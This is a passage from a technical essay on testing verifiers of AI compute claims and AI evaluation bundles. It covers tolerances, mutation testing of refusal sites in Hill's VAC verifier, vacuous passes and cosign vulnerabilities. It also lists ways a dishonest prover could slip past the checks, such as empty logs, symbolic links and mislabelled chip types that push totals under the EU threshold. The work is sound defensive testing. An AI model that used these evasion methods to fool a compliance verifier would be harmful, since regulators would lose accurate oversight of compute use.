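If the parties agree on a tolerance of 0.5 per cent, or 36,000 chip-hours, the tester should try gaps of 35,999, 36,000 and 36,001, and the rule must state whether a gap of exactly 36,000 passes. If an inspector's count puts the capacity at 7.2 million chip-hours, the missing rack leaves a gap of 57,600, which fails at 0.5 per cent but would pass at 1 per cent. A missing server with eight chips leaves a gap of only 5,760 and passes at either tolerance. A tolerance is suitable for measurements, but chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so a single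 unlisted chip should fail the inventory check whatever the total.

An operator who conceals 0.4 per cent of its compute every month stays within the tolerance all year, but these small gaps can add up. Honest errors would sometimes go in the other direction, so twelve gaps of the same size and direction should lead to an investigation. The benign control is a year of ledgers with errors of similar size in both directions.

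Some variation has an innocent cause that the verifier can confirm. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that training speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day, because warmer air affects how fast the chips can run. A rule that attributes every dip in speed to diverted work would flag this pattern daily.

### Malfunction or cheating

Cankaya notes that a repeated calculation can give the wrong result because someone tried to cheat, because a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or because the checking software has an error. An agreement between rival states would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a violation. But detection is much less useful if a cheater can pass off the evidence as a malfunction.

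Cankaya assumes a prover that will cheat only if it expects to escape notice. Such a prover is deterred when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain from cheating. If the prover can explain away half of the detected cases, the effective chance of detection halves, and the verifier needs either more checks or heavier penalties to compensate.

This design calls for a different response to each of three kinds of failure. If the prover can't produce the traffic behind a hash, or produces traffic that doesn't match it, the prover fails the challenge outright. If the repeated calculation gives a different result, the parties investigate. If the trusted computers disagree with each other, no verdict is released and the disagreement is investigated. A challenge set should include all three kinds of failure and check that the verifier gives each a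 different reason code.

Repeated faults can be more informative than single ones. Suppose a rack's power meter fails on one day in a thousand. With 125 racks, about four failures would be expected in a month, and ten or more would occur by chance in only about one month in 190. The parties could agree in advance on how many failures would prompt an investigation. Cankaya proposes such a limit for the sealed computers, partly because a dishonest verifier could trigger faults on purpose to leak information about the prover's work.

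If failures occur at random, all four would fall in hours that the ledger lists as idle only about once in 43,000 months. This pattern is suspicious, but it may have an honest explanation, because technicians prefer to replace meters while a rack is idle. A tester can build two packets with four failures each, one with repair orders that match the gaps and one without. For the packet without matching orders, the verifier should return "inconclusive" for the affected hours with a code such as METER_GAP, and refer the pattern for investigation. It shouldn't return a code such as CHEATING, because no record in the packet establishes intent.

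Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. The verifier could ask for clarification, investigate a particular point, demand more intrusive checks on part of the data centre, have the chips paused temporarily, or impose partial penalties. When a customer rents chips from a cloud company, the verifier also has to work out which of them is responsible. The cloud company is likely to notice undeclared work on its own chips before an outside verifier does. If it had a duty to report such work, a prompt report would suggest that the customer was responsible, while a failure to report would cast suspicion on the company.

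## Do the tests reach every refusal? The VAC verifier

Each faulty receipt, packet and ledger described so far tests a rule that somebody thought to test. A tester can also start from the verifier's code, list every refusal site (a place where the code rejects a record), and check whether any test would fail if that rejection stopped working. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, did this for a verifier of AI evaluation results and found that two thirds of its refusals could stop working without any test failing.

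The verifier is part of VAC (Verifiable Agent Claims), Hill's format for publishing evaluation results that a stranger can check offline. VAC doesn't cover compute use, but its evidence bundles resemble audit packets. A bundle contains result files, a hash of each file, headline numbers and a list of checks that recompute those numbers from the files. When the verifier accepts a bundle, the headline numbers go into a public registry.

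Hill wrote the verifier, its tests and the measuring tools, and every bundle in the registry comes from Hill's projects. The figures below therefore describe one system, measured by its author. The only outside evidence is an audit by another engineer, Giulio D'Erme.

### A check with nothing to compare

One of D'Erme's test bundles declared 9,999 verdicts, although the original results file held three. D'Erme replaced that file's contents with a four-byte empty value and recorded the correct hash of the replacement. The verifier confirmed the hash, recomputed the totals from the empty value, found no figure that contradicted the declared count and reported a pass.

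A compute packet could fail in the same way if it declared 5.76 × 10^24 FLOP and included an empty job log. A verifier that checks the log line by line for contradictions would find none because the log has no lines.

Hill calls it a vacuous pass when the verifier accepts a record although a comparison it should have made was missing, was skipped or had nothing to compare. The idea comes from formal verification, in which engineers check a design against logical rules. A rule such as "every request is eventually acknowledged" holds trivially if no request ever arrives. Hill cites IBM researchers who found that about a fifth of the rules typically passed trivially in the first round of checking a hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem.

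Cosign, a widely used tool for signing and verifying packaged software, has had the same fault. It can check whether a package has a signed statement of a particular type, such as a list of its components. According to NIST's *CVE-2022-35929 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, versions before 1.10.1 reported success if the package had any validly signed statement, even if none was of the requested type. In one case, cosign confirmed a component list for a package that had a signed vulnerability report but no component list. A compute verifier with this fault might look for job 40's power log, find only a signed scheduler log and report that the power log was in order.

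A similar fault appeared in another cosign command four years later. OSV's *Cosign's verify-blob-attestation reports false positive when payload parsing fails* (2026) describes how the command could print "Verified OK" for a validly signed statement that had the wrong type or that it couldn't read. The fault affected users who had not turned on a separate check of the contents.

### Four more unchecked obligations

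Hill adopted D'Erme's correction for the empty file, then searched the corrected verifier by hand and found four more vacuous passes:

| What the verifier should have done | When it failed to do so | Similar gap in a compute verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Compare every headline number with the recomputed one | The number was stored as text | A FLOP total stored as text |
| Make sure that some check reads every listed file | The bundle had no check for the file | A power log that no rule reads |
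| Refuse labels it doesn't recognise | A severity label had unfamiliar capitals, so it counted as zero | An unknown chip type that counts as zero speed |
| Require the fields that tie results to a particular test set-up | The fields were absent | A receipt with no run number |

The unrecognised labels reduced one bundle's vulnerability score from 0.45 to zero, although the bundle's results recorded three failed cases. A similar error could affect a compute claim just as much. The developer who ran 174 jobs performed 1.002 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU threshold. A verifier might look up each chip's peak speed in a table and use zero for any type it can't find. A capitalisation error in the chip type on one job's receipt would then lower the total to 9.96 × 10^24, and the developer would appear to be under the threshold.

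VAC's specification allowed two of these four gaps. It stated that an unknown severity counts as zero and that non-numeric values in the summary need no comparison. A tester who took the expected verdicts from the specification would have labelled both kinds of faulty bundle as valid, so Hill had to correct the specification as well as the code.

The missing fields show why a challenge set should delete values as well as corrupt them. VAC refused a bundle with wrong values in those fields and listed each one in its report, but it accepted the same bundle with the fields removed. The code compared the values only if both were present, so the party supplying the bundle could avoid the comparison by leaving one out. The list of checks had a similar gap, because after D'Erme's correction VAC refused a bundle if a check was broken but not if it was missing.

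### Disabling one refusal at a time

Finding four faults by hand doesn't show how many other refusals lack a test. To measure that, Hill used mutation testing, in which the tester deliberately damages a program to see whether its tests fail. Refusal-site mutation testing applies this to the statements that reject a record:

1. Run all the tests on the undamaged verifier, and stop if any of them fails.
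2. List the refusal sites. In VAC, each is a statement that adds a named reason to a list of failures, so a text search can find them. The verifier accepts a bundle if the list is still empty at the end.
3. Disable one refusal by replacing its statement with an instruction that does nothing.
4. Run the tests again. The damage counts as caught if an ordinary software test fails, if a known valid bundle no longer passes, or if the verifier no longer refuses one of the stored tampered bundles. Otherwise the damage has survived.
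5. Restore the statement and repeat with the next one.

The result is a score:

score = refusals caught / (refusal sites − excluded sites)

The excluded sites are refusals that no bundle can trigger. One handles a file that becomes unreadable just after the verifier has read it.

Suppose the tester disables a compute verifier's CHIP_HOURS_MISMATCH refusal. If the challenge set includes the re-signed receipt that states 4,000 chip-hours instead of 40,000, the damaged verifier accepts it and the test fails, as it should. But if the only such case is the edited receipt with its old signature, the damaged verifier still rejects it because of the signature, and a test that looks only for a rejection passes. The chip-hours refusal then counts as a survivor, which reveals the input masking even if the tester didn't suspect it.

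Mutation testing would also have helped cosign's developers. When cosign verifies an entry in a public log of signatures, it should compare the entry with the software's hash, signature and key. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22703* (2026) reports that the developers had already fixed a fault in this comparison, but a later reorganisation of the code brought it back. Under certain settings, cosign would then accept any genuine log entry, including one for unrelated software. The developers restored the comparison and added tests to stop it being lost again. Mutation testing can reveal that such a test is missing before anyone removes the check by accident.

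Hill acknowledges that most of the method already existed. Software testers have long deleted single statements to see whether a test fails, and some have deleted the statements that signal an error. Hill's narrower version counts only a verifier's own refusals.

Researchers who evaluate a checker more often damage its input. In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) planted 547 defects in diagrams of software concepts, one at a time, and asked language models to compare each diagram with a written description. Across six combinations of model and instructions, the models found 82.4 per cent of the defects. One model found 86.6 per cent, but only 35.5 per cent of its complaints about undamaged diagrams were valid, so it may have found some defects just by complaining often. Damaging the input works even when the tester can't see inside the checker,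 as with two of the three models here.

A tester can do both. *Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) describes a checker for scientific arguments that AI agents write in a formal language. The checker has fourteen classes of rejection, each with a minimal faulty program. He and Liu also removed three whole checks, one at a time, and reran 655 inputs after each removal, much as Xia and colleagues removed bindings from ReplayAudit. Hill's deletions are finer because they remove single refusals, and one check may contain several. Hill's deletions also differ from the ClaimReceipt tests, which removed fields from the evidence and left the verifier unchanged.

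### What 114 tests and 16 tampered bundles caught

When Hill first measured the verifier, it had 112 refusal sites, 114 ordinary tests and 16 tampered bundles. The tests caught the loss of 37 refusals and missed the other 75, for a score of 37/112 = 0.330. The largest group among those 75 was 26 refusals that compare a stated total with one recomputed from the raw results. A compute verifier would depend heavily on refusals of this kind.

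Some of the 75 might have been impossible to trigger, in which case losing them would do no harm. Hill didn't check each one at the time, but later found only a handful in the whole program that no bundle could reach. Three of the four faults found by hand each stopped one of the surviving refusals from working, so the score had pointed to the right parts of the code, along with 72 other places to check.

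Hill created the 16 tampered bundles to show that the verifier could refuse a bad bundle. They added nothing to the 37 in the combined run because the ordinary tests already included all 16. When Hill scored the bundles alone, they caught the loss of ten of the 112 refusals (0.089).

This part of the test checks only whether the verifier refuses each bundle, so 16 bundles can detect the loss of at most 16 of the 112 refusals (16/112 = 0.143). If a bundle triggers exactly one refusal, the verifier accepts it only when that refusal is disabled, and the test then fails. If a bundle triggers two refusals, disabling either one leaves the other, so the verifier still refuses the bundle. Six of the 16 bundles did not detect the loss of any refusal.

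This ceiling applies only to tests that ignore the reason for a refusal. If the test compares the verifier's full list of reasons with the expected list, a bundle that triggers two refusals can reveal when either is missing. A compute challenge set that records reason codes can therefore test more refusals with the same number of packets. It will still leave some refusals untested if developers keep adding rules and nobody adds cases.

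### Testing known faults or every refusal

Hill then tried two remedies. Following the usual response to an audit, Hill fixed the four faults found by hand and added a tampered bundle to test for each. The verifier then refused all four forgeries, but the score hardly changed, at 39/119 = 0.328.

The denominator grew because the fixes needed seven new refusals. The tests caught the loss of two of these. They also caught the loss of 37 of the 112 original refusals, the same number as before the fixes. Closing the four holes was worthwhile, but it did not extend the tests to the rest of the verifier.

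Next, Hill added a test for each of the 75 refusals that had survived the first measurement. Each test expects an exact list of reasons. Some needed rewriting because the bundle was failing on an outdated hash and never reached the arithmetic that the test was meant to cover. With these tests, the score rose to 112/119 = 0.941. Later work covered the remaining refusals:

| Stage | Refusal sites | Excluded | Caught | Score |
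|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the four fixes | 112 | 0 | 37 | 0.330 |
| Four faults fixed, with a tampered bundle for each | 119 | 0 | 39 | 0.328 |
| 75 tests added for surviving refusals | 119 | 0 | 112 | 0.941 |
| Gaps closed in the checks on several projects' bundles | 134 | 1 | 126 | 0.947 |
| Remaining refusals covered | 146 | 3 | 143 | 1.000 |

The final version has 146 refusal sites, but the perfect score is 143/143 because no bundle can trigger the other three.

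The comparison between the two remedies is unfair. The first consisted of four fixes and four bundles, and Hill then added the second, a set of 75 tests, on top of it. The score also favours the second remedy because it counts refusals whose loss makes a test fail, and Hill wrote the 75 tests to fail when those refusals were lost. A better comparison would give both remedies the same number of tests and then damage the verifier in some way other than removing refusals, such as reversing comparisons in its code. Hill proposes to choose such a set of changes in advance, but hasn't yet done so.

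*All Green, Still Broken* (Bilal and Mughal, 2026) reports a result similar to the weak one for the first remedy. It describes a website for finding rented homes that had 1,553 automated tests. All of them passed on every change, yet faults kept reaching users. About 44 per cent of 252 fixes concerned conditions that tests of single components can't check, such as the behaviour of a real browser. One fault reached users twice because the test added after the first repair ran without a browser, as had the tests that originally missed it. This is also a study of one system by its own developers, who sorted the fixes by keywords in the descriptions.

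Hill's table makes progress look steadier than it was. In the full series of measurements, the score fell four times, although the number of refusals caught never fell. After a perfect score of 131/131, a new feature added twelve refusals, and the score dropped to 139/143 = 0.972. Hill now runs the measurement automatically and blocks any change that leaves the score below 0.99. An earlier limit of 0.94 had blocked one of Hill's own changes, which added a comparison without a test.

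Even an automatic limit can mislead if the number of refusal sites changes unnoticed. In an experiment, Hill moved four refusals into one shared statement. The verifier behaved exactly as before, but the count fell from 146 to 143, and a test that triggered any one of the four would now count as reaching all of them. The measuring program therefore has to check the count against an expected number, and Hill has since made it stop if the count is wrong.

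### Checks that nobody wrote

A score of 143/143 means that disabling any one of the 143 refusals makes at least one test fail. A missing check can't lower the score, because it has no refusal to disable. For example, the method could not have found the missing rule about unchecked files, because the verifier had no refusal for that fault until Hill added one.

D'Erme found another such omission on 18 August 2026. A symbolic link is a file that points to another file, and most programs follow it automatically. D'Erme replaced one of a bundle's result files with a link to an identical file outside the bundle. The verifier followed the link, found the right hash and reported that the bundle was complete. Hill reproduced this on the version with the perfect score. That version refused a bundle with an extra file and one with a single added byte, so the relevant checks were working. It also refused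 the linked bundle once Hill had deleted the outside file.

The verdict therefore depended on which computer ran the verifier. If a compute packet had a link in place of its utilisation log, the packet might pass on the prover's machine, but an inspector who checked it back at the office would find the log missing. Hill did not fix this fault before publishing the paper, because the fix adds refusals and would have changed the count behind every figure.

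D'Erme also pointed out a gap in the verifier that affected Hill's standard valid example. That bundle states accuracies of 0.66 and 0.9 for one AI system, but the failures recorded in the same file imply lower figures. The verifier compares accuracy with recorded failures only for artificial control data, so it accepted the bundle. Like the zero peak memory in AIR's valid example, this inconsistency shows that testers need to examine their valid examples as carefully as their negative cases.

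A refusal can also have a test and still apply the wrong limit. Hill's method removes a refusal but doesn't alter the condition that triggers it. A compute verifier that calculates the 30 per cent margin from the measured figure instead of the reported one could therefore get a perfect score, as long as some test exceeded both limits. The score also omits six of VAC's rejections because they don't use the statement that the text search looks for.

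A tester can look for missing checks by altering the evidence instead of the verifier. VAC now requires at least one check to refer to each listed file, but a check could open a file and ignore most of its contents. For 11 of these references, Hill changed a value in the file and updated the recorded hash to match. The verifier still accepted four of the altered bundles. The unchecked values were fairly minor, including a version number and a count in a written summary. A tester could do the same with each field of a compute packet, signing the packet again after every change. If the verifier accepts the altered packet, either the field doesn't matter to the claim or a check is missing.

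The rule about unchecked files also exposed gaps in genuine bundles. Three of the five projects in Hill's registry listed files that no check read. Most of these were reports for people to read, and the data behind them had checks. A compute packet could have the same weakness if the verifier recomputed the totals from the receipts but never compared them with the summary page that a regulator reads.

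### When the test program measures nothing

Seven times during the study, Hill's own tools appeared to work while measuring nothing:

| Apparent result | What had happened |
|---|---|
| The verifier refused all 16 tampered bundles | The verifier had not started |
| It refused all 16 again in a later run | A wrong path had stopped it from starting |
| An altered bundle passed | The alteration had failed, so the bundle was still valid |
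| A fifth fault in the verifier | The test had used an outdated copy of the code |
| A perfect score of 119/119 | Some tests were failing before Hill disabled anything |
| The paper's abstract contained the new results | The editing command had found no text to replace |
| The automatic tests included bundles from other projects | The program looked in the wrong folders and skipped those tests |

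The perfect score came just after the four fixes. Under the new rule about unchecked files, the verifier correctly refused two real bundles that two older tests still required it to accept. Those tests failed on every run, so the measuring program counted every disabled refusal as caught. The true score was 39/119. This is why the method begins by running the tests on an undamaged verifier.

In both runs where the verifier failed to start, the test program counted any error as a refusal. A compute test program with this flaw would also have passed the message verifier that stopped with an unhandled error on 280 of Alshammari and Bahsi's malformed inputs. Compute test programs should count a crash as a failed test. They should also submit a valid packet in every run, since a verifier that doesn't start can't accept one. For skipped tests, Hill proposes making the whole run fail if the other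 projects' files are missing.

D'Erme found another problem by downloading the project with the default settings of Git for Windows, a common tool for copying source code. The download changed the invisible characters at the ends of lines, which changed the files' hashes. The verifier still refused all 20 tampered bundles in the later collection, so a test that checked only for refusals would have passed. But for 14 of them, it reported a hash mismatch instead of the reason the bundle was supposed to trigger. It also refused the valid bundle, reporting 13 hash mismatches.

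## What a challenge set should cover

Hill's verifier refused all 16 tampered bundles, but most of its refusals were still untested. The other cases had gaps too:

| Case and object tested | Faulty cases | Honest cases | Source of the faults | Who set the expected verdicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wycheproof: signature libraries | 474 in one ECDSA file, faulty and honest together | Included in the 474 | Published attacks | The project's cryptographers | Rejections for the wrong reason count as passes |
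| AIR: inference receipts | 17 | 2 | The format's rules | The format's author | No named test for replay or for evaluation receipts |
| ReplayAudit: fine-tuning runs | 3 in the main run | 1 run, audited 29 times | The designers' list of attacks | The designers | A false loss outside the random sample |
| ClaimReceipt: records of AI negotiations | 11 | 8 | The designers | The designers, before writing the verifier | Work that never received a ticket |
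| Evidence bundles: messages between AI agents | 17 | 1,200 in separate timing tests | Single changes to valid bundles | The designers | A genuine result from the same examination, swapped in |
| Data centre ledger: a month of chip-hours | 5 | 2 | Constructed example | Arithmetic | Nobody has run it on a verifier |
| VAC: AI evaluation results | 16 | 1 | The verifier's author | The verifier's author | 102 of 112 refusals |

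The counts aren't comparable. A library can check a Wycheproof signature in a fraction of a second, whereas the three ReplayAudit faults needed a six-minute training run. Alshammari and Bahsi warn that their totals don't estimate a false acceptance rate.

In five of the seven cases, the people who designed the verifier or the format also chose the faults and the expected verdicts. VAC shows why this is risky. D'Erme, the outside auditor, had questioned the zero weight for unknown severity labels, but the specification stated that it was intended, which seemed to answer the question. The zero weight was one of the four gaps Hill later found by hand.

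### Eight aims

A compute challenge set should have a list of things to exercise, not a target number of cases. The earlier cases suggest eight:

| Aim | Case behind it | Example for a compute packet |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger every refusal rule alone | VAC's untested refusals | Re-signed receipt with only the chip-hours wrong |
| Leave out every required document once | ClaimReceipt's 13 removals | Packet without its utilisation log |
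| Break every relation between records | ReplayAudit's removed bindings | Receipt for a job that the manifest doesn't list |
| Swap in genuine documents | The swapped scan results | Receipt from another attempt at the same job |
| Test both sides of every tolerance | The ledger's 30 per cent margin | Totals just inside and just outside the margin |
| Submit records in sequence | AIR's untested replay rule | The same receipt twice |
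| Include honest but unusual records | The valid signature that elliptic rejected | Training run with repeated calculations |
| Include undetectable faults, labelled as such | ClaimReceipt's work without tickets | Shortened manifest with no earlier copy on file |

To test one rule in isolation, the tester has to know which comparison caused the rejection. Xia and colleagues audited three dishonest training runs in three ways each, and the verifier rejected the run all nine times because the recomputed update norm differed from the recorded one. Two of those runs had altered learning rates, but the nine rejections don't show whether the verifier would notice a false learning rate if the recorded norm were correct. Some rules, such as the ledger's check for double booking, fail only when another rule fails too, so the tester needs the verifier's full list of reasons to test them.

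A challenge set should test missing and damaged documents separately, even when the document is optional. One of Alshammari and Bahsi's profiles doesn't require a witness's signature. Under it, their verifier accepted bundles without the signature but rejected bundles with an invalid one. If a compute claim has an optional power log, the set should include a packet without the log, which should pass, and a packet with a corrupted log, which should fail.

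When two records are compared, either one can contain entries missing from the other. Zhao recommends checking an agent's log against an independent record in both directions, which can expose invented actions as well as omitted ones. In a compute packet, a receipt for an unlisted job refutes the claim that the manifest is complete, while a listed job without a receipt leaves that claim undecided.

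Swaps can involve more than one document. *Axient* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes evidence packages for financial software that runs partly on a blockchain, and includes a test for records spliced together from different runs. Every record must belong to the same declared run, and the verifier must compare the identifiers with a commitment fixed in advance. Without that commitment, somebody could replace every file, recompute every checksum and submit a package with no internal contradictions. A challenge set for compute claims should therefore include a complete, valid packet from another run of similar size, submitted to support the wrong claim.

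Exact limits make boundary cases easy to write. Tsyrulnikov requires any nonce in an AIR receipt to be between 8 and 64 bytes long, so nonces of 7, 8, 64 and 65 bytes test both ends. For text fields, the draft only recommends a maximum of 1,024 bytes and lets each verifier set its own limit, so a field of 1,025 bytes has no single correct verdict. The tester should either label both verdicts as permissible or specify the verifier's setting.

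A sequence of submissions can also show whether a refused one changed the verifier's stored data. When Alshammari and Bahsi tested the software that issues their evidence, it refused ten requests whose earlier event failed a check, but only after adding an entry for each to the log. A compute verifier could make a similar mistake by storing a receipt's identifier before checking the signature. Anyone could then submit a forged copy of a receipt, and the verifier would refuse the genuine one as a replay. To test for this, the challenge set should submit the forgery first and then the genuine receipt. The verifier should reject the forgery and accept the genuine receipt.

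An honest record may look unusual only because of the computer that reads it. D'Erme found that an early version of Hill's verifier didn't specify a text encoding, so the same bundle could pass on one machine and fail on another with a different default encoding. Testers should run the benign controls on every operating system that inspectors use.

Undetectable faults need a different kind of expected verdict. If a developer deletes job 30 from a manifest that nobody else has seen, the right verdict is whatever the verifier returns for an honest developer who ran only 29 jobs. That may be acceptance or "inconclusive", depending on how much the verifier's rules rely on the manifest. Zhu and Chang report faults of this kind as a remaining risk and don't count them as misses. Nechepurenko uses a separate label, NOT_EVALUATED, for properties outside the tested scope. A compute set needs both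 labels because the verifier needs new evidence to catch an undetectable fault, while an untested fault only has to be tested.

Evaluators should report results separately for each aim, without an overall percentage, which can hide a serious failure. A verifier could pass 199 of 200 cases and still fail to reject a forged signature. Nechepurenko allows a claim to pass only if every required test passes, so extra successes can't make up for a failure.

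### Seventeen rules in a fixed order

The European identity wallet study, *Who Assures the Verifier?*, is the clearest example of rule coverage. Its 17 rules follow a transaction from the service's registration and request for data, through the user's credential, to what the service does with the data. Each rule has its own reason code, which is the expected result for one to four of the 30 invalid transactions. The other six transactions are valid and vary the purpose and the data requested.

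Rule coverage is a limited measure here because, as in AIR, one rule may have several parts. The last wallet rule fails if the evidence about the software version, policy, registration or reason is incomplete, but the whole rule would count as covered after a test of only one of these.

The order of the rules determines the reason code when several faults occur together. Suppose a service with a suspended registration submits a credential with an invalid signature. One program might reasonably report the suspension and another the signature. The study requires the code from the first rule that applies, which here is R_RP_SUSPENDED. Checking the registration first also saves the verifier from doing cryptography for a service it should refuse anyway. A compute verifier needs a similarly fixed order, or a rule that it reports every failure.

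Three programs, written in Python, JavaScript and jq, each applied the rules to all 36 transactions. In all 108 runs, the verdicts and reason codes matched the expected ones. This is good evidence that the rules are clear enough to program in different styles, but weak evidence that they are the right rules, because the same person wrote the rules, the test generator, the expected verdicts and all three programs.

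Common authorship matters because programs written by the same author can share the same errors. Suppose that each of three programs has a one in ten chance of misjudging a certain kind of record. All three will misjudge it one time in a thousand if their errors are unrelated, but one time in ten if the errors come from a shared misunderstanding. If the author of a compute verifier misread the 30 per cent margin, three programs and an answer key based on that misreading would all agree.

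Nechepurenko makes the same point about two languages that share a faulty specification. He distinguishes several kinds of separation, including different code, separately running systems and different operators. The wallet programs have different code but a single operator. The study itself proposes that at least three independent products run the same signed cases, and that outsiders write some new ones. It also includes an inspection of the source code of three public wallet verifiers, but not a run of the 36 transactions on them.

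### Pairs of faults and pairs of honest features

Seventeen rules make 17 × 16 / 2 = 136 pairs. In some pairs, one record can't break both rules. If the verifier can't read a record, it can't find any other fault in the contents, which removes 16 pairs. A service that never registered also can't have a suspended registration. About a hundred pairs remain, and the wallet study can have tested only a few of them separately. If 17 of its 30 invalid transactions each break one rule, only 13 are left for combinations.

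If a tester can read the code and sees that the program works down a fixed list and stops at the first failure, 16 tests are enough to confirm the order, one for each pair of neighbouring rules. A tester who can't see the code should try every possible pair, because a program with branches might apply a different order in different situations.

Pairwise testing is a standard way to cover combinations with few tests. Researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, studied reports of software failures and found that most involved one condition or a combination of two. Progressively fewer needed three or more, and none they examined needed more than six. A test set that includes every pair of values should therefore catch many faults without trying every possible combination.

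Suppose an honest compute packet may have any of four unusual features: repeated calculations, a restarted job, a replacement chip and a late submission. There are 16 combinations, but five packets are enough to cover every pair. One packet has none of the features, and the other four have three each, with a different feature missing from each packet. For any two features, the five packets include both, neither, and each one without the other. These packets could expose a verifier that handles repeated calculations and restarts correctly when they occur separately, but allows for repeated calculations only in a job's last attempt.

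Faults can't be combined in a few packets as usefully as honest features can. Eight packets would be enough to cover every combination of broken and intact for each pair of 17 rules, if all the combinations were possible. But most of those packets would break many rules at once, and a verifier that reports only the first failure would hide the rest. Fögen and Lichter studied this problem, called input masking. Honest features don't cause it because none of them should stop the verifier.

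A better method is to break one rule at a time in each of the five honest packets. With 17 rules, this gives 85 negative cases. They would show, for example, whether the verifier still detects false chip-hours when a job has restarted. The pairs of faults then form a separate group of tests for precedence.

### What a clean score says about the miss rate

A verifier that catches every fault in a test may still miss others. If its true miss rate is p, the chance that it catches all of n randomly drawn faults is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

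upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 11 faults the bound is 23.8 per cent. In other words, a verifier that missed almost a quarter of all faults would still have a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. The results from the earlier cases would give these bounds if the cases were random:

| Clean result | Cases | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| ClaimReceipt's harmless variations | 8 | 31.2% (false rejections) |
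| ClaimReceipt's faults | 11 | 23.8% |
| First set of altered evidence bundles | 17 | 16.2% |
| Invalid wallet transactions, for each program | 30 | 9.5% |
| Size needed for a bound below 1% | 299 | Just under 1% |

A single miss would raise the number of cases needed for a bound of 1 per cent from 299 to 473.

None of the first four bounds is justified, because people chose those cases by hand. The formula assumes that each case is drawn independently and at random from the faults the tester wants to generalize about. Designers tend to choose faults they have already thought of and have usually written a check for. Alshammari and Bahsi's 17 rejections would suggest a miss rate of at most 16.2 per cent, but none of the 17 cases contained swapped results from the same examination, so they provide no evidence about that fault.

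Repeating the same tests doesn't solve the problem. The three wallet programs correctly rejected the same 30 faulty transactions, making 90 rejections in total. These aren't 90 random trials, so the 3.3 per cent bound that 90 such trials would give doesn't apply.

To use the formula properly, a tester needs a program that generates faults at random. It could pick a job, a field and a type of change from a published list, then re-sign the packet. A clean result on 299 such packets would support the claim that the verifier misses less than 1 per cent of the faults this generator produces. But if the generator only flips random bytes in signed records, a verifier could pass all 299 tests by checking signatures alone. A dishonest prover also won't choose faults at random, and will look for the ones the verifier misses.

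For verifiers that use random checks, the pass mark has to be a detection rate, as in ReplayAudit's random audits. In a side experiment, Xia and colleagues changed one number in the result of a large multiplication, and a random check found the error in 99 of 100 trials. In the other trial, the random challenge happened to contain only zeros, so the error had no effect on the check's result.

The pass mark must also allow for chance variation in the test results. In their sampling simulation, Xia and colleagues ran 1,260 configurations 500 times each and compared the observed detection rates with the expected ones. In one configuration, the expected rate was 9.8 per cent and the observed rate was 7.0 per cent, just outside the usual 95 per cent margin of error. Seventeen configurations fell outside that margin, fewer than the 63 or so expected by chance. If a tester runs 20 independent tests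 of this kind and fails a verifier for any result outside the margin, a sound verifier will fail about 64 per cent of the time. The tester should use a wider margin or repeat borderline tests with new random draws.

### Public and held-out sets

Anyone can rerun a public challenge set, compare verifiers on it and dispute its labels, as the Go developers did with certificate chains. Developers can also run it after every change, which is the main purpose of Wycheproof today. But they may fit the verifier to the set, often without meaning to, by repairing whatever fails and stopping when everything passes. Hill's first four repairs, for example, left most refusals untested.

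After an outside language model misjudged most of the faults, Zhu and Chang worked out an amendment to their specification that would state when each fault occurs. They didn't adopt it, partly because they would have had to test it on the same 11 faults that had prompted it. They had also held back one of those faults, the repeated run that hides an earlier attempt, and the verifier detected it. This result is slightly stronger than those for the other ten, though the same team wrote the case and the verifier.

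A held-out set stays secret until the test, so developers can't prepare for its particular cases. But they also can't check its labels, so a wrong label could cause an honest developer to fail with no way to appeal. Developers also learn more about the set each time they find out which cases failed, and after several rounds it may be little better than a public one.

A compute regulator could publish a large test set for daily use and give a smaller secret set to an independent body. That body would publish a hash of the secret set before the test so that it couldn't change the cases after seeing a developer's results. After the test, it would release the cases with their expected verdicts, which developers could dispute before the result became final. It would also add those cases to the public set and write new secret ones. The body might also publish its fault generator and keep only the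 random seed secret, but a generator produces only the kinds of fault its author thought of, so people would still have to write some cases by hand.

Full publication isn't always practical. Xia and colleagues' archive contains 1,689 source files but only the locations and hashes of 172 large files of training data and model states, so outsiders can check the recorded decisions but can't repeat every audit. Real compute packets may also contain trade secrets. For identity wallets, *Who Assures the Verifier?* suggests publishing synthetic cases and possibly restricting evidence from real transactions to accredited laboratories, supervisors and investigators. It also suggests showing the public only broad reason codes, because detailed ones could reveal how the verifier works, though testers would still need the detailed codes.

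### Versions and retests

A test result should identify the exact verifier, settings, rules and challenge set that produced it. The wallet study publishes one hash for its rules and another for its 36 transactions, so a reader can tell whether either has changed. Zhu and Chang kept the two earlier versions of their specification unchanged, each with its own hash. Xia and colleagues separately report 59 passed tests for their main program and 288 for another, because no single program passed all 347.

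When a rule changes, the old cases should keep their old labels. Suppose the European Commission reduced its margin from 30 to 20 per cent. A report of 3.84 × 10^24 operations against a true figure of 4.98 × 10^24 would pass under the old rule and fail under the new one. The tester should leave the existing case tied to the 2025 guidelines and add another with a new number. Nechepurenko points out that something can pass an older set of requirements and fail a stricter one without having got worse, and that the earlier result remains valid for its original scope. If nobody recorded an expected result at the time, the tester should leave the field empty and note why, because a value added later would look as if it had been set in advance.

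Developers should rerun the whole set after any change that could affect a verdict. This includes changes outside the verifier's own code, such as a new version of the cryptographic library, a different operating system, an updated list of trusted chip keys or a corrected table of chip speeds. The wallet study recommends declaring in advance which events require a retest. Otherwise, a developer could decide after each update that it was too small to matter.

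The old version of a verifier is useful in these retests. After adding a new type of receipt, Alshammari and Bahsi turned off the new requirement and repeated 1,920 earlier checks of swapped and damaged evidence, along with 470 checks of malformed inputs and their controls. Every verdict was as expected, including the wrong acceptances by the version without the earlier correction. If that version had rejected the swapped results, the testers would have known they were running the wrong program or the evidence had changed.

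### Test keys that production systems must refuse

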